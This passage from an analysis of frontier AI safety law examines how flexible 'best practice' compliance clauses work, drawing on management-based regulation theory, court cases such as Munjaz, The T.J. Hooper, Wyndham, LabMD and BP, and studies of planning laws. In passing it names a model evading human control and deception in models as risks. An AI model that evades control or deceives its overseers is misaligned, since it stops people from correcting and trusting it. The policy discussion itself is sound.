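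Results in frontier AI are hard to measure too, because nobody can count the catastrophes that a safety measure prevented. Tests for dangerous capabilities are the obvious substitute, but the science behind them is immature. Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025), in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, point to "the lack of rigorous science of AI evaluation".

The technology also changes quickly. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes the frontier as "in constant and rapid motion" and proposes regulating companies instead of particular models. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) warns against heavy regulation based on technical assumptions that can later change. Its main example is pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data. Because pretraining takes enormous computing power,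 regulators could use the amount of computing power to identify the most capable models. That measure becomes less reliable if developers find other ways to improve models.

Frontier developers, however, differ from one another much less than food plants do. A handful of companies train similar kinds of model, sell them for similar purposes and face similar dangers. *Leashes, not guardrails* (Coglianese and Crum, 2025) recommends management-based rules for AI as a whole, citing lower pollution and less food-borne illness under such rules. Much of its argument is that AI is too varied for one safety test to cover self-driving cars, cancer screening and social media feeds.

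That argument applies only partly to frontier developers. A single general-purpose model has many uses, and Coglianese and Crum think it is harder to write a performance test for one than for an AI braking system. But the uses vary more within each company's product than between companies, so officials could in principle write one demanding rule for all the companies. The main difficulty would be keeping it up to date.

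Having so few companies also makes close supervision easier. Coglianese and Lazer think that agencies with many sites and few staff lack the resources to approve every safety plan in advance. This appears to be why US officials don't pre-approve fish processors' plans, while Canada's better-funded regulator does. An agency supervising half a dozen frontier developers could read every plan in full.

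The best kind of rule can also vary within one company, since Coglianese and Lazer's test can be applied to parts of a problem as well as to the whole. A regulator can test security by hiring attackers to try to steal a model's weights, so a performance-based rule suits security better than it suits a risk such as a model evading human control. Coglianese and Crum likewise accept some fixed rules for well-specified risks. For example, a regulation could require a chatbot to give crisis hotline details when a user asks for self-harm instructions.

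### Why a firm would write a good plan

Even where management-based rules suit a sector, firms may write bad plans. Coglianese and Lazer model a firm's decision in two stages. The firm first decides whether to spend C on planning, then whether to carry out the plan for a net gain of M, which is negative if the plan costs more than it returns. P₁ is the expected penalty for not planning, and P₂ is the expected penalty for planning but not following through.

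The firm makes a plan if E(M) − C > −P₁, where E(M) is the payoff it expects from the second stage. In the second stage, it carries out the plan if M > −P₂.

If a firm would profit from both planning and carrying out the plan, it needs no legal duty. If it wouldn't pay for a study but would gain from acting on the results, a duty to plan is enough. Massachusetts relied on this when it required factories to look for ways to use fewer toxic chemicals but didn't require them to adopt any. Coglianese and Lazer think that in the most common case firms wouldn't profit from either planning or carrying out the plan, so the regulator has to enforce both.

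Requiring firms to act on what they find can discourage them from looking. In one of Coglianese and Lazer's examples, a firm sees a 10% chance that a study will reveal a way to gain $1 million, so the study is worth up to $100,000 to it. If there is also a 10% chance that the study will reveal something that benefits only the public, and the regulator would then make the firm spend $2 million on it, the expected payoff falls to minus $100,000 and the firm skips the study.

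A frontier developer faces a similar choice over a test that might reveal a dangerous capability, because a bad result could oblige it to add expensive safeguards. SB 53 requires large developers to write something on each of its ten topics, so they can't avoid planning, but they can leave out such a test. Coglianese and Lazer expect that if a regulator can't evaluate firms' planning, firms will tend to carry out the least expensive plans.

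Neither California nor Illinois has anyone judge whether a framework's safety measures are good enough. Hired auditors may also be lenient with their clients. Illinois bans payment that depends on the audit's result, but a developer can still hire a different auditor the following year.

Agencies may lack the specialists needed to evaluate plans. The US Department of Agriculture had inspectors in every meat plant it regulated. But Coglianese and Lazer describe a 2002 review by Congress's auditors, which found that the inspectors could judge whether a plant followed its plan but not whether the plan was sound. Officials in the two largest inspection offices said it could take up to five more years to review all the plans.

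If a law asks for "appropriate" procedures, neither the firm nor the inspector may know what that means, and an inspector who is too friendly with the firm can read it generously. If the law lists every procedure, the firm loses its freedom to choose. Non-binding guidance is one way to avoid both problems. The Food and Drug Administration lets a food processor depart from its guidance if other measures are equally safe, but the processor must establish scientifically that they are adequate. Under SB 53, a developer that rejects NIST's guidance doesn't have to establish that its own measures are adequate.

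### Choosing from a menu

How safely a legislature can let developers choose depends largely on how much of the harm they would bear. In the following example, which uses invented figures, an accident would cause $1 billion of damage, and the industry accepts three ways of guarding against it.

| Practice | Yearly cost | Yearly chance of accident | Total expected cost | Cost to a firm bearing 10% of the harm | Cost to a firm bearing 50% of the harm |
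|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | $1m | 3% | $31m | $4m | $16m |
| Middle | $4m | 1% | $14m | $5m | $9m |
| Strict | $10m | 0.5% | $15m | $10.5m | $12.5m |

The total is the cost of the practice plus the expected harm. For the basic practice, that is $1 million plus 3% of $1 billion, or $31 million. The middle practice is best for society because it has the lowest total, $14 million.

A firm that bears half of the harm picks the middle practice without any rule, but a firm that bears a tenth picks the basic one, which saves it $1 million a year and costs society $17 million. A firm that bears a share s of the harm expects to pay 1 + 30s (in millions of dollars) for the basic practice and 4 + 10s for the middle one. The two are equal when s is 0.15, so free choice works well in this example only if firms bear more than 15% of the harm. No firm would choose the strict practice, even if it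 bore all of the harm.

Now suppose a regulator makes every firm use the strict practice, for a total cost of $15 million. This is $16 million less than the cost under the basic practice and $1 million more than under the middle one. If the regulator can't tell which kind of firm it is dealing with, the rule still has a lower expected cost than free choice as long as there is more than a 1 in 17 chance (about 6%) that the firm would otherwise pick the basic practice.

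This result holds only because the strict practice is nearly as good as the best one. If that practice cost $40 million a year, the rule would be worse than the laxest free choice. The rule could also go out of date. If attackers found a way around the strict practice and the chance of an accident rose to 3%, firms would have to keep spending $10 million a year on protection no better than the basic practice provides, until the regulator changed the rule.

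The regulator could instead set a baseline that forbids only the basic practice. Both kinds of firm would then pick the middle practice. To write this rule, the regulator needs to know that the basic practice is inadequate, but not which of the other two is better.

A fine could have the same effect. The firm that bears a tenth of the harm saves only $1 million by choosing the basic practice, so an expected fine of slightly more than that would lead it to choose differently. If the regulator caught one offender in four, the actual fine would have to exceed $4 million. But under a duty to consider or describe best practices, the firm would not be fined for choosing the basic practice, because the industry accepts all three practices.

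Nobody knows what share of the harm real frontier developers would bear. Courts can make them pay damages, but only if victims can trace the harm to a particular AI model. Coglianese and Lazer describe the same difficulty with food poisoning, which investigators often can't trace to one processing plant. A company also can't pay more than it owns, so one with $50 billion in assets would bear at most 5% of a $1 trillion catastrophe. But a company may fear for its reputation, and its managers may care about safety for its own sake. The menu model also assumes that firms know the odds of an accident. A developer that thought the basic practice left a 0.3% chance of one, instead of 3%, would choose that practice even if it expected to pay for all the harm.

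### When best practice means what everyone else does

The menu model takes the list of accepted practices as given, but developers help decide what is on it. The circularity problem is that if "industry best practice" means whatever comparable firms do, those firms can all lower it together and still truthfully say that they follow it.

Suppose the firm that bears a tenth of the harm would face an expected fine of $2 million a year for doing less than its rivals. If the rivals use the middle practice, the firm pays $5 million to match them and $6 million, including the fine, to drop to the basic one, so it matches them. If they use the basic practice, it pays $4 million to match them and $5 million to do better, so it matches them again. Both outcomes are stable, so comparing firms with their rivals can keep them all at a low level of safety as easily as at a high one.

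Developers can reach the low level of safety without conspiring. A new danger has no established response, so the first cheap one may become the norm. Several companies racing to release models might also drop the same slow test. A developer that wants to do more may worry that courts will later hold it to its own higher level. But a developer with an unusually cheap safety method would gain if courts held its rivals to that level too.

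Legislators can define best practice by named sources outside the industry, or by practices that independent experts recognise, rather than by what developers do. Suppose the $2 million fine in the example applied to any firm that fell short of a named standard requiring the middle practice. That practice would then be each firm's cheapest choice, whatever its rivals did. SB 1047's March 2024 draft used both kinds of definition.

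Some suitable sources already exist. *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (2025) adapts NIST's framework and ISO/IEC 23894, a standard on AI risk management, to general-purpose models. It argues that if such practices became the norm, developers could stay competitive without compromising on safety. Outside guidance can also be stricter than what developers already do. NIST's generative AI profile recommends having a plan for halting the development or deployment of a system that poses unacceptable risk, and *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) reports that many frontier developers didn't appear to have one.

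Courts can also reject a careless custom as a defence. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) notes that in English negligence law, an accepted professional practice must withstand "logical scrutiny".

These anchors help only if they are independent and well informed. A standards committee full of developers' employees could write the basic practice into its standard, and the legislature would have anchored best practice at the wrong level. Academics can't recognise a good practice they have never seen. In *Between Rigor and Reality* (2026), a study of people who develop AI safety benchmarks, participants from industry described relying heavily on internal evaluations, which companies rarely share or open to outside scrutiny. California, New York and Illinois don't name any outside source in their clauses, so each developer can choose its own.

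### Starting with principles and moving towards rules

Schuett and colleagues recommend starting with broad principles, such as reducing risks "to an acceptable level", and adding specific rules later. Developers would have a lot of freedom in the early stage, but regulators would supervise them closely. Regulators would have powers to demand information and investigate, and some of their staff might work permanently in developers' offices. Before releasing a new system, a developer might have to submit a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is safe enough. Regulators could order changes to inadequate practices, and independent organisations would test models and check that developers followed their own policies.

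Schuett and colleagues would set the level of detail separately for each safety measure. They think officials can already write a specific list of the information developers must report about their models. But they would keep requirements for checking training data abstract, because nobody yet understands the full range of risks a dataset can create. They also warn against too much detail in voluntary standards. This matters for flexible compliance clauses because if a standards body settles on the wrong test too early, a law that refers to its standard will contain the same mistake.

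US nuclear regulators, by contrast, started with concrete rules written by in-house experts and later adopted a more principle-based approach. Schuett and colleagues say that starting with rules might also suit AI if adequate safety measures existed, if academics and other outsiders could improve on them as well as developers can, and if legal certainty were a main goal. They didn't think that was the case in 2024.

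Their recommendations rest on seven assumptions, some of which look stronger than others after the events of 2025 and 2026:

1. The risks are poorly understood and change quickly. This still looks right. In February 2025, *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* described a likely shift in how developers make models more capable. That June, Bommasani and colleagues reported that experts still disagreed about how probable severe harms were.

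2. Many safety practices are new. This has become less true of written policies, as the EU's 2025 code of practice and developers' published frameworks show. Testing is less settled. *Between Rigor and Reality*, from November 2026, still calls for shared standards on when to update or retire a safety benchmark.

3. Developers are best placed to invent safety practices. They employ many of the leading researchers and can give them unrestricted access to models. The internal evaluations that industry participants described in 2026 fit this assumption, but outsiders can't tell how good those evaluations are. Outsiders might also invent more if companies gave them better access.

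4. Developers' incentives differ from the public interest. The lobbying against New York's RAISE Act is only weak evidence of this, since companies also lobby against badly written rules. Schuett and colleagues say this assumption doesn't clearly favour either approach. A developer that can't be trusted to choose its own measures may also try to game specific rules.

5. Regulators have limited expertise and information. Bommasani and colleagues found "systemic opacity in key areas" in 2025. Thanks to California's reporting duties, regulators should know more than they did in 2024, and New York's office and Illinois's audits will add to that, but regulators may still see little of companies' internal testing.

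6. Regulators are better at judging companies' practices than at writing detailed rules. The European Commission may provide the best test, now that it can fine providers whose alternative methods it finds inadequate. The FRONTIER Act would divide the work almost the other way round, with a federal official writing minimum requirements and private verifiers judging the largest developers. The trouble that meat inspectors had in evaluating safety plans also suggests that judging is harder than this assumption implies.

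7. Frontier developers can handle legal uncertainty. They are certainly rich enough. The December 2025 executive order added uncertainty of another kind, about whether state AI laws will survive at all. A developer can afford that too, but it might respond by putting off spending on compliance until the courts or Congress settle the matter.

Moving from principles to rules also requires someone with the authority to write the rules. New York's new office has some of that authority. No California agency has it under SB 53, so if a particular test proved useful, the state legislature would probably have to pass another law to require it.

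## What courts and enforcement agencies have made of such clauses

An open-ended duty means little until a judge or an inspector applies it. Courts and agencies have done so many times outside AI, with wording close to that of the AI laws. The best-known disputes involve a psychiatric hospital that departed from an official code, tugboats without working radios, a hotel chain with weak passwords and an oil refinery that set its own limit for pressure loss.

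### A duty to consider

Staff at Ashworth, a high-security psychiatric hospital in England, sometimes confine a violent patient alone in a room, a practice known as seclusion. The Mental Health Act 1983 requires the health minister to publish a code of practice to guide hospitals, and the 1999 edition called for a doctor to review each seclusion every four hours, or 42 times a week. Ashworth wrote its own policy, with two medical reviews a day from the second day and only three a week from the eighth, although nurses would still check on the patient every two hours. A patient named Munjaz, whom staff had secluded four times in 2001 and 2002, argued that the policy was unlawful.

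English judges gave the code three different weights as the case moved up through the courts. According to *Judicial recognition of the status of the Code of Practice*, the first judges treated it as guidance that a hospital could depart from unless the departure was irrational. The Court of Appeal was much stricter, holding that a hospital could depart from the code only for a good reason connected with an individual patient or a well-defined group of patients, and not as a matter of general policy.

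The final ruling, the House of Lords' *R (on the application of Munjaz) v Mersey Care NHS Trust* (2005), fell between the two. Lord Bingham called the code "guidance and not instruction", but held that a hospital should depart from it "only if it has cogent reasons for doing so". Ashworth had such reasons. The code's drafters had written for mental hospitals in general and hadn't dealt with high-security patients or seclusions lasting more than a few days. In the hospital's experience, patients secluded for over a week didn't change quickly, and it took time to confirm an apparent improvement. Four psychiatrists and two nursing directors gave evidence in support. Eminent experts disagreed, but Lord Bingham said it wasn't the job of judges to settle debates about professional practice.

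Two of the five judges dissented in *Regina v Ashworth Hospital Authority*, and one of them, Lord Steyn, agreed with the Court of Appeal that no hospital could set the code aside by policy. Foster notes in *One Code to rule them all, one code to bind them* that the ruling matters for the status of the whole code, not just the part on seclusion.

Under the *Munjaz* test, a developer couldn't have met SB 1047's duty to "consider" guidance with a memo that simply said none of the guidance suited its systems. It would have needed reasons specific to its models, and a court would have read them closely. But a developer with good reasons could have done far less than the guidance recommended, even if most outside experts thought the developer was wrong.

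An American court might not even go that far. Lord Bingham gave the code great weight because the minister had consulted widely on it, Parliament could have rejected it, and detained patients are vulnerable to abuse. NIST consults the public on its guidance, but no legislature approves it. "Industry best practices" have no agreed text for a developer to depart from. Ashworth's managers were also a public body, and English courts routinely review the reasons given by public bodies but not those given by private companies.

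The nearest American cases come from environmental law. Under the National Environmental Policy Act, federal agencies must study the environmental effects of major projects before approving them. In *Robertson v. Methow Valley Citizens Council* (1989), the US Forest Service had studied a proposed ski resort in Washington State, found that it could harm the local mule deer, and granted a permit anyway. An appeals court ruled that the agency first had to produce a complete plan for limiting the damage. The Supreme Court disagreed, holding that an agency that has properly studied a project's effects may approve it even if doing so is unwise.

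A duty to consider still has some force. Courts have sent many environmental studies back because an agency overlooked something, and agencies have responded with very long studies. If a California court had read SB 1047 the same way, a developer could have broken the duty by ignoring an obviously relevant NIST document, or by having no record that anyone had read it, but not by reading the document and choosing a weaker test. The American reading seems more likely for SB 1047, because legislators had deleted the word "implement" from the same clause a few months earlier.

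### When a whole industry does too little

The Southern District of New York's decision in *The T.J. Hooper* (1931) concerned two tugs, the *T. J. Hooper* and the *Montrose*, that were towing barges up the Atlantic coast from Hampton Roads, Virginia, in March 1928. A storm broke on 9 March, and two barges sank with their cargo of coal. Forecasters had broadcast a radio warning the day before, but neither tug had a working receiver. The cargo owners argued, among other things, that this made the tugs unseaworthy.

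In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), the Second Circuit upheld a ruling against the owner of tugs that lacked working radios and missed a storm forecast. Most tug companies at the time didn't supply radios to their crews, so the owner could say it had followed common practice. Judge Learned Hand rejected this defense. He wrote that common practice is usually a good guide to what is prudent, but that a whole industry may have "unduly lagged in the adoption of new and available devices", and that courts ultimately decide what care requires. Radios were cheap and fairly reliable by then, and a tug pulling a string of barges is badly exposed to the weather. Other tugs on the same route had received the forecast and sheltered behind the Delaware breakwater.

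Courts still rely on the decision. Go Syfert's *The Tj Hooper* lists later cases that quote it, including one from Ohio in 1999 about a train derailment and one from New York in 2000 about cargo that had to stay at a set temperature.

Hand's principle is the main legal answer to the circularity problem. Under SB 1047's duty of reasonable care, a court could have used the principle to fault several developers that had all skipped the same bioweapons test.

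Such a case would have been harder to decide than the *Hooper*, though. A judge can understand what a radio does and what it costs. Before finding that every leading developer should have run a particular test, a judge would have to decide whether the test works, probably after hearing conflicting expert testimony. The principle is easiest to apply to a cheap precaution that at least one competitor already uses. Encrypting stored model weights might qualify, while a new method for detecting deception in models probably wouldn't.

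The argument that a whole industry is lagging requires a duty of care. SB 53 doesn't contain one, so California's Attorney General can't use the act to make that argument. Someone harmed by a model could still sue the developer for negligence under ordinary law. SB 53 might help with such a suit, because a lawyer can search other companies' published frameworks for precautions the developer left out.

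### Reasonable security, with no list of measures

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces a ban on "unfair" business practices. In 1914 Congress considered listing those practices but decided against it. Since 2005 the agency has used the ban against companies that protect customers' data poorly, even though the statute doesn't mention passwords or firewalls. Two companies challenged the agency in court, with differing results.

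Hackers broke into the hotel company Wyndham's computer systems three times in 2008 and 2009. They took payment card details from more than 619,000 customers, which led to at least $10.6 million in fraud. According to the FTC, Wyndham let its hotels store card details in readable text and connect to its network without firewalls. One hotel ran an operating system that had gone more than three years without a security update. At least one hotel used "micros" as both the user name and the password for remote access to its system.

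In *Federal Trade Commission v. Wyndham Worldwide Corporation* (2015), Wyndham argued that nobody had told it which security measures the law required. The Third Circuit had "little trouble rejecting this claim". The statutory test is whether a practice is likely to cause consumers substantial injury that they can't reasonably avoid and that no benefit outweighs, so a company can compare the probability and size of the harm with the cost of better security. The judges accepted that some cases would be borderline, but said a company has fair notice if it can reasonably foresee that a court might find against it. Wyndham's case wasn't borderline, because the FTC had accused it of having no firewalls at critical points, rather than weak ones. After the second break-in, at the latest, Wyndham should have foreseen that a court might rule against it.

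The judges also considered FTC documents that Wyndham could have read. A 2007 FTC guidebook for businesses listed good practices, including firewalls, strong passwords and a plan for responding to break-ins. The list wasn't binding, but the judges thought it could have helped Wyndham see that its security might fall short. The FTC had also published earlier complaints against other companies. The judges compared one of these, against CardSystems Solutions, with the complaint against Wyndham and found a close match for every allegation against Wyndham. They conceded that it might be unfair to expect companies in 2008 to have read such documents, but Wyndham hadn't claimed to be unaware of them.

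Non-binding guidance can thus count against a company even if no law requires the company to consider it. A developer with a duty of reasonable care would struggle to claim it didn't know about a precaution that NIST had publicly recommended. The ruling also suggests that a duty like the one in SB 1047 would have survived a vagueness challenge, at least from a developer that had done almost nothing. The ruling is much less helpful to a developer that tested for six weeks when a rival tested for eight.

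Wyndham claimed in its privacy policy that it protected customers' data "by using industry standard practices". The FTC said this was deceptive, though that accusation wasn't part of the appeal. An AI developer that made the same vague claim in its framework, but did clearly less than the industry does, could face a similar accusation under SB 53's ban on materially false statements.

The second company, LabMD, was a small laboratory that tested samples for cancer. Against company policy, its billing manager had the file-sharing program LimeWire on her computer, and she had shared her documents folder. This gave anyone on the network access to a 1,718-page file with the names, birth dates and social security numbers of 9,300 people. After an investigation and a long administrative case, the FTC ordered LabMD to set up a security programme "reasonably designed" to protect personal information.

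In *Labmd, Inc. v. Fed. Trade Comm'n* (2018), the Eleventh Circuit assumed that LabMD's poor security had been unfair but threw out the FTC's order because it required the company to meet "an indeterminable standard of reasonableness". The judges imagined a later hearing on whether LabMD had obeyed. The FTC's expert testifies that a reasonable programme must include some measure, x, and LabMD's equally qualified expert testifies that it needn't. The order doesn't settle the question, so the FTC can't prove a violation. If the judge adds x to the order, the FTC can come back for y and then z, until the court is in effect managing the company's security.

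The judges also described an order that would probably have been enforceable. If the FTC had complained only about LimeWire, it could have ordered LabMD to make it impossible for employees to install unauthorised programs.

Together, the two rulings let an agency rely on a vague duty to find a company's past conduct unlawful, but not to order its future conduct. Under the reasoning in *LabMD*, an Attorney General seeking an injunction under SB 1047 would therefore have had to name the measure the company had failed to take. A judge who granted the injunction would have turned the flexible clause into a prescriptive rule for that company.

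SB 53 partly avoids this problem because each developer writes its own specific duties. But if a framework contains only a promise to "draw on relevant standards where appropriate", a court would still hear two experts disagree about whether a standard was relevant and appropriate.

*LabMD* has limited weight as a precedent because it binds federal courts only in Alabama, Florida and Georgia and concerns the orders of one federal agency. The law review comment *Policing Cyberspace* argues that the decision added to the confusion about the FTC's powers and seriously constrained the agency. Since the decision, the FTC has continued to bring data security cases, with more detailed orders.

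### Letting the employer choose the engineering practice

The US rule on chemical process safety, in force since 1992, contains perhaps the closest match to "industry best practices" in any established safety law. Employers must document that their equipment complies with "recognized and generally accepted good engineering practices". The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the federal workplace safety agency, first proposed to refer to codes and standards. It switched to the broader phrase, which it didn't define, after people commented that some of those standards might be out of date.

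An employer first finds a source that covers its equipment. This can be an engineering society's standard, a trade association's pamphlet, a manufacturer's recommendation, the company's internal standard, or a code that many states have adopted, such as the National Electrical Code. None of these ranks above the others. For example, the American Petroleum Institute (API) and ISO publish similar but not identical documents on installing relief valves, and OSHA accepts either. If the chosen source leaves some hazards uncovered, the employer has to add others. The employer then documents that its equipment complies, and inspectors check the equipment against the source the employer chose.

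This freedom has limits. An employer can't use a guide to ammonia refrigeration in an oil refinery. Picking individual provisions from several standards may also be a violation, because standards bodies write their requirements as packages. If a standards body weakens a provision too much, OSHA can decide that the provision is no longer good practice, as it has done before.

Standards bodies use "shall" for minimum requirements and "should" for recommendations. OSHA told its inspectors how to treat each word in *RAGAGEP in Process Safety Management Enforcement* (2015), whose title uses the industry's abbreviation for "recognized and generally accepted good engineering practices." Within a year, the agency replaced it with new instructions under the same title (2016).

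| What the employer did | June 2015 | May 2016 |
|---|---|---|
| Departed from a "shall" | OSHA presumes a violation | OSHA presumes a violation, but the employer can explain why its approach is still accepted good practice |
| Departed from a "should" | Inspector checks whether the alternative is at least as protective | No presumption; inspector checks whether the alternative is accepted good practice |
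| Did something it "should not" do | OSHA presumes a violation | No presumption; same check as for "should" |
| Used its own internal standard | It must protect at least as well as published standards | It must be accepted good practice |

Suppose an industry guide recommends that a tank "should" have two pressure gauges, and a plant installs only one. In 2015 an OSHA inspector would have asked whether the plant's arrangement was as safe as two gauges. In 2016 the inspector would have asked only whether it was an accepted good practice. An arrangement could pass that test and still protect workers less well than two gauges would. OSHA called the 2016 version a clarification with no substantive change, but it is more lenient on these points.

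The wording of the rule hadn't changed. The strictness of a flexible clause can therefore depend on instructions that an agency rewrites without a vote. The difference between "shall" and "should" would matter a lot for AI, because NIST presents the measures in its generative AI profile as suggested actions. If officials took OSHA's 2016 approach, even a law requiring developers to follow the profile might leave them free to depart from most of it.

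OSHA can also penalise an employer that meets a published standard but breaks its own stricter internal rules, much as California can penalise a developer that breaks its own framework.

BP tested the clause in a case about its refinery in Oregon, Ohio. In 2010, after a three-month inspection, OSHA issued a citation with 65 contested items and proposed $2.87 million in penalties. Many of the items concerned relief valves, which release material when the pressure in a vessel gets too high. Friction in the pipe leading to a valve lowers the pressure at the valve. If the loss is too large, the valve can open and close rapidly, or "chatter", until it fails and releases flammable material.

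OSHA said the pressure loss could never exceed 3% of the pressure at which the valve opens. BP's policy allowed up to 7% on existing equipment if the loss was small enough for the valve to stay open. Both sides relied on the same API document, which recommends that the loss "should not exceed 3 percent" but adds that an "engineering analysis" may justify more. API doesn't explain how to do such an analysis. BP's analysis was, in effect, a statement in its policy that experience had shown valves would stay open under the policy's conditions.

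The dispute went to the Occupational Safety and Health Review Commission, an independent body that hears appeals against OSHA's citations and had never ruled on the phrase before. In *Secretary of Labor v. BP Products North America, Inc* (2018), the commissioners rejected OSHA's claim that 3% was the only accepted limit. They said the most relevant source was the one the employer had relied on, and that the API document openly allowed more than 3%.

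OSHA based its case on the 3% limit. It never argued, as a fallback, that BP's analysis was not thorough enough, so the commissioners didn't decide that question. A better-prepared case might have ended differently. BP had lowered its limit to 5% about six weeks after the inspection began.

BP did lose on two items. The refinery, built in 1919, still had some pipes connecting its firefighting water to other water systems. BP's expert agreed that nobody would design a refinery that way now. A few months before the inspection, BP's auditors had told the company to analyse the hazard, and it couldn't produce a record of doing so. The commissioners upheld these items without requiring OSHA to prove that the connections were dangerous.

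Eight years after the citation, the final penalty was $7,000, about 0.25% of what OSHA had proposed. *Petroleum Refineries*, in the trade magazine EHS Today, concluded that the rule was "now less of a threat to industry employers".

An AI regulator enforcing a similar clause would probably have the same difficulty. To penalise a developer for its choice of test, the regulator would have to prove that the test fell outside everything the industry accepts, which is hard when accepted practice includes an exception for expert judgement. Proving that the developer had no written analysis would be much easier. California's developers are in a stronger position than BP was, since SB 53 doesn't require their chosen practices to be generally accepted or good.

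### Following a framework as a defence

Ohio's Data Protection Act, which took effect in November 2018, rewards companies that follow a recognised framework instead of punishing those that don't. If hackers steal personal data and the victims sue the company for failing to use reasonable security, it has a complete defence if it proves that it had a written cybersecurity programme that "reasonably conforms" to a framework on the state's list. The defence covers negligence and similar claims but not breach of contract.

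The list includes NIST's Cybersecurity Framework, two of NIST's more detailed security catalogues, the federal government's security programme for cloud services, the Center for Internet Security's controls and the ISO 27000 family of standards. Companies that must already follow federal security rules for health or financial data can rely on those rules. The payment card industry's standard counts only alongside another framework. When the publisher of a framework revises it, companies have a year to comply with the new version. Legislators also wrote that the act doesn't set a minimum standard, so a company doesn't break the law by ignoring the list.

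Other states have passed similar laws, though the protection varies. Utah adopted a similar defence in 2021, but a company can't use it if it knew of a specific threat and didn't act in reasonable time. Connecticut's law, passed the same year, protects companies only from punitive damages, which a court can add to punish bad conduct. Iowa followed Ohio's model in 2023. Texas passed a version in 2025 that shields businesses with fewer than 250 employees from punitive damages.

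Eight years after Ohio's law took effect, there's no well-known judgment in which a defendant won by using it. This may be due more to how data breach lawsuits proceed than to the defence itself. Judges dismiss many of them early because the victims can't show a loss, and most of the others settle. A company can rarely win on this defence early, because it has to present evidence about its security, which means opening its internal records to the other side. NIST doesn't certify companies, so whether a programme "reasonably conforms" could again depend on conflicting expert testimony. The defence may still help companies negotiate smaller settlements, but those are usually private.

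For AI, the lack of judgments means nobody can say how much conformity is enough. Texas's AI law uses a similar phrase, "substantially complies", for NIST's generative AI profile. Conformity is easier to judge in cybersecurity, because several of the frameworks on Ohio's list contain specific controls that an expert can check one by one. A company can show that it encrypts a database more easily than it can show that it has substantially complied with a suggestion to assess a model's risks.

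### Which disputes reach a court

Companies and agencies settle most disputes, so court rulings come from an unusual minority of cases. The FTC had brought more than 50 data security actions by August 2015, according to the law firm Wiley's *Third Circuit Green Lights FTC Data Security Authority* (2015). The Third Circuit noted that the vast majority of such cases had ended in settlement. Wyndham also settled, a few months after losing its appeal, so no court decided whether its security had been unreasonable.

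Companies that keep litigating also tend to have more at stake than the penalty. BP had about 1,800 relief valves at the refinery and was already spending $6 million on a project to check them. The API and two other trade associations filed briefs in the case because the result would affect other refineries. LabMD had already stopped operating and had almost no assets left when it asked the court to overturn the FTC's order. Companies that agreed to better security in a settlement, or adopted it after reading about another company's, don't appear in the case law.

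With so few rulings, the details of a single case matter a lot. One more dissenting vote would have reversed *Munjaz*, and the outcome for BP depended on how OSHA had framed its citation. There are far fewer frontier developers than refineries or hotel chains, so courts may take many years to produce a comparable set of rulings on AI.

The rulings also provide little evidence about safety. The judges in *Munjaz* didn't decide whether fewer medical reviews were bad for patients, and Munjaz didn't claim that having fewer reviews had harmed him. The commissioners in BP's case didn't decide whether a valve with a 7% pressure loss was dangerous. To find out whether a type of rule prevents injuries, researchers have to compare many workplaces, including those that never had a dispute.

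## What statistical studies of regulated firms found

Researchers have studied laws and codes that set a duty but left firms much choice in how to meet it, and the results vary. Factories cut their toxic releases under laws that required them to plan, but chemical companies that signed a shared code improved no faster than those that didn't. Most UK-listed companies followed their corporate governance code, though those that departed from it seldom gave a useful reason. German banks that estimated their own risks underestimated them.

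### Laws that made factories plan

In the 1990s, 14 US states had laws like the Massachusetts one described earlier, which required factories to track their use of certain toxic chemicals and look for ways to use and release less of them.

Bennear (2007), in *Are management-based regulations effective?*, compared just over 31,000 plants in states with and without these planning laws. Toxic releases fell further at the plants that had to plan. Of the four studies, only this one found a better result where firms were left to choose.

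In a simplified version of the comparison, with invented figures, releases from an average plant fall from 100 tonnes to 60 in states with planning laws and from 150 to 120 elsewhere. Plants in the states with the laws cut 40 tonnes and the others cut 30, so the researcher attributes the extra 10 to the laws. That's only right if both groups would have cut the same amount without the laws.

There is some reason to doubt this. Speir's *Leveraging the Private Sector* reviews a book in which Bennear had written about the same laws a year earlier. Releases at first seemed to be falling much faster in the states with planning laws, but those states already had lower releases before the laws took effect, which weakened the case that the laws had caused the fall. A lower starting point doesn't by itself invalidate a comparison of changes, but it suggests that the two groups of states differed in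 other ways. A state that passes a planning law may also have tougher inspectors, or industries that were already giving up toxic chemicals.

Another difficulty is that the plants report their own releases. *The Impact of Quasi-Regulatory Mechanisms on Polluting Behavior*, which also deals with pollution prevention plans, notes that closer monitoring could push reported releases up or down, depending on whether regulators can verify the reports. A plant that expects an inspector to check its figures may start counting releases it used to leave out, so its reported total rises even if it pollutes less, while one that expects no check can lower its reported total without reducing its pollution.

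In other research in the book, Robert Kagan interviewed the managers of 14 pulp mills around the world and sorted them by attitude before looking at any pollution data. According to Speir, mills run by "True Believers" in environmental protection had a quarter to a third of the water pollution of mills run by "Reluctant Compliers". A rule that lets managers choose the measures will therefore get very different results from different managers. But Kagan also found that the industry's largest gains over time came when governments tightened their standards, and that cost kept even the keenest managers from getting far ahead of their competitors.

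A factory survey in the same book supports a similar conclusion. Managers reported the clearest progress on energy use, recycling, hazardous waste, and leaks and spills, all of which they could deal with on site. Large cuts in air and water pollution usually need new equipment that head office has to pay for. The evidence is weak because the survey recorded only what managers believed about their own plants, but it fits the theory that a duty to plan works best where acting on the plan is cheap.

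### The chemical industry's shared code

In 1984 an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The public blamed the whole chemical industry, and by 1990 only 14% of Americans had a favourable opinion of it, down from 30% in 1980. In October 1989 the Chemical Manufacturers Association, the main US trade body, responded with a programme called Responsible Care, which every member had to adopt.

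The programme's six codes contained more than 100 management practices but set no targets for results. The pollution code, for example, called for "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases" without saying how much. A company could meet it by redesigning its production process or by using less paper in its offices. Each company assessed its own progress once a year and sent the association a report signed by the chief executive. One of the association's board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist", and by the time of the study the association had never expelled a member for falling short.

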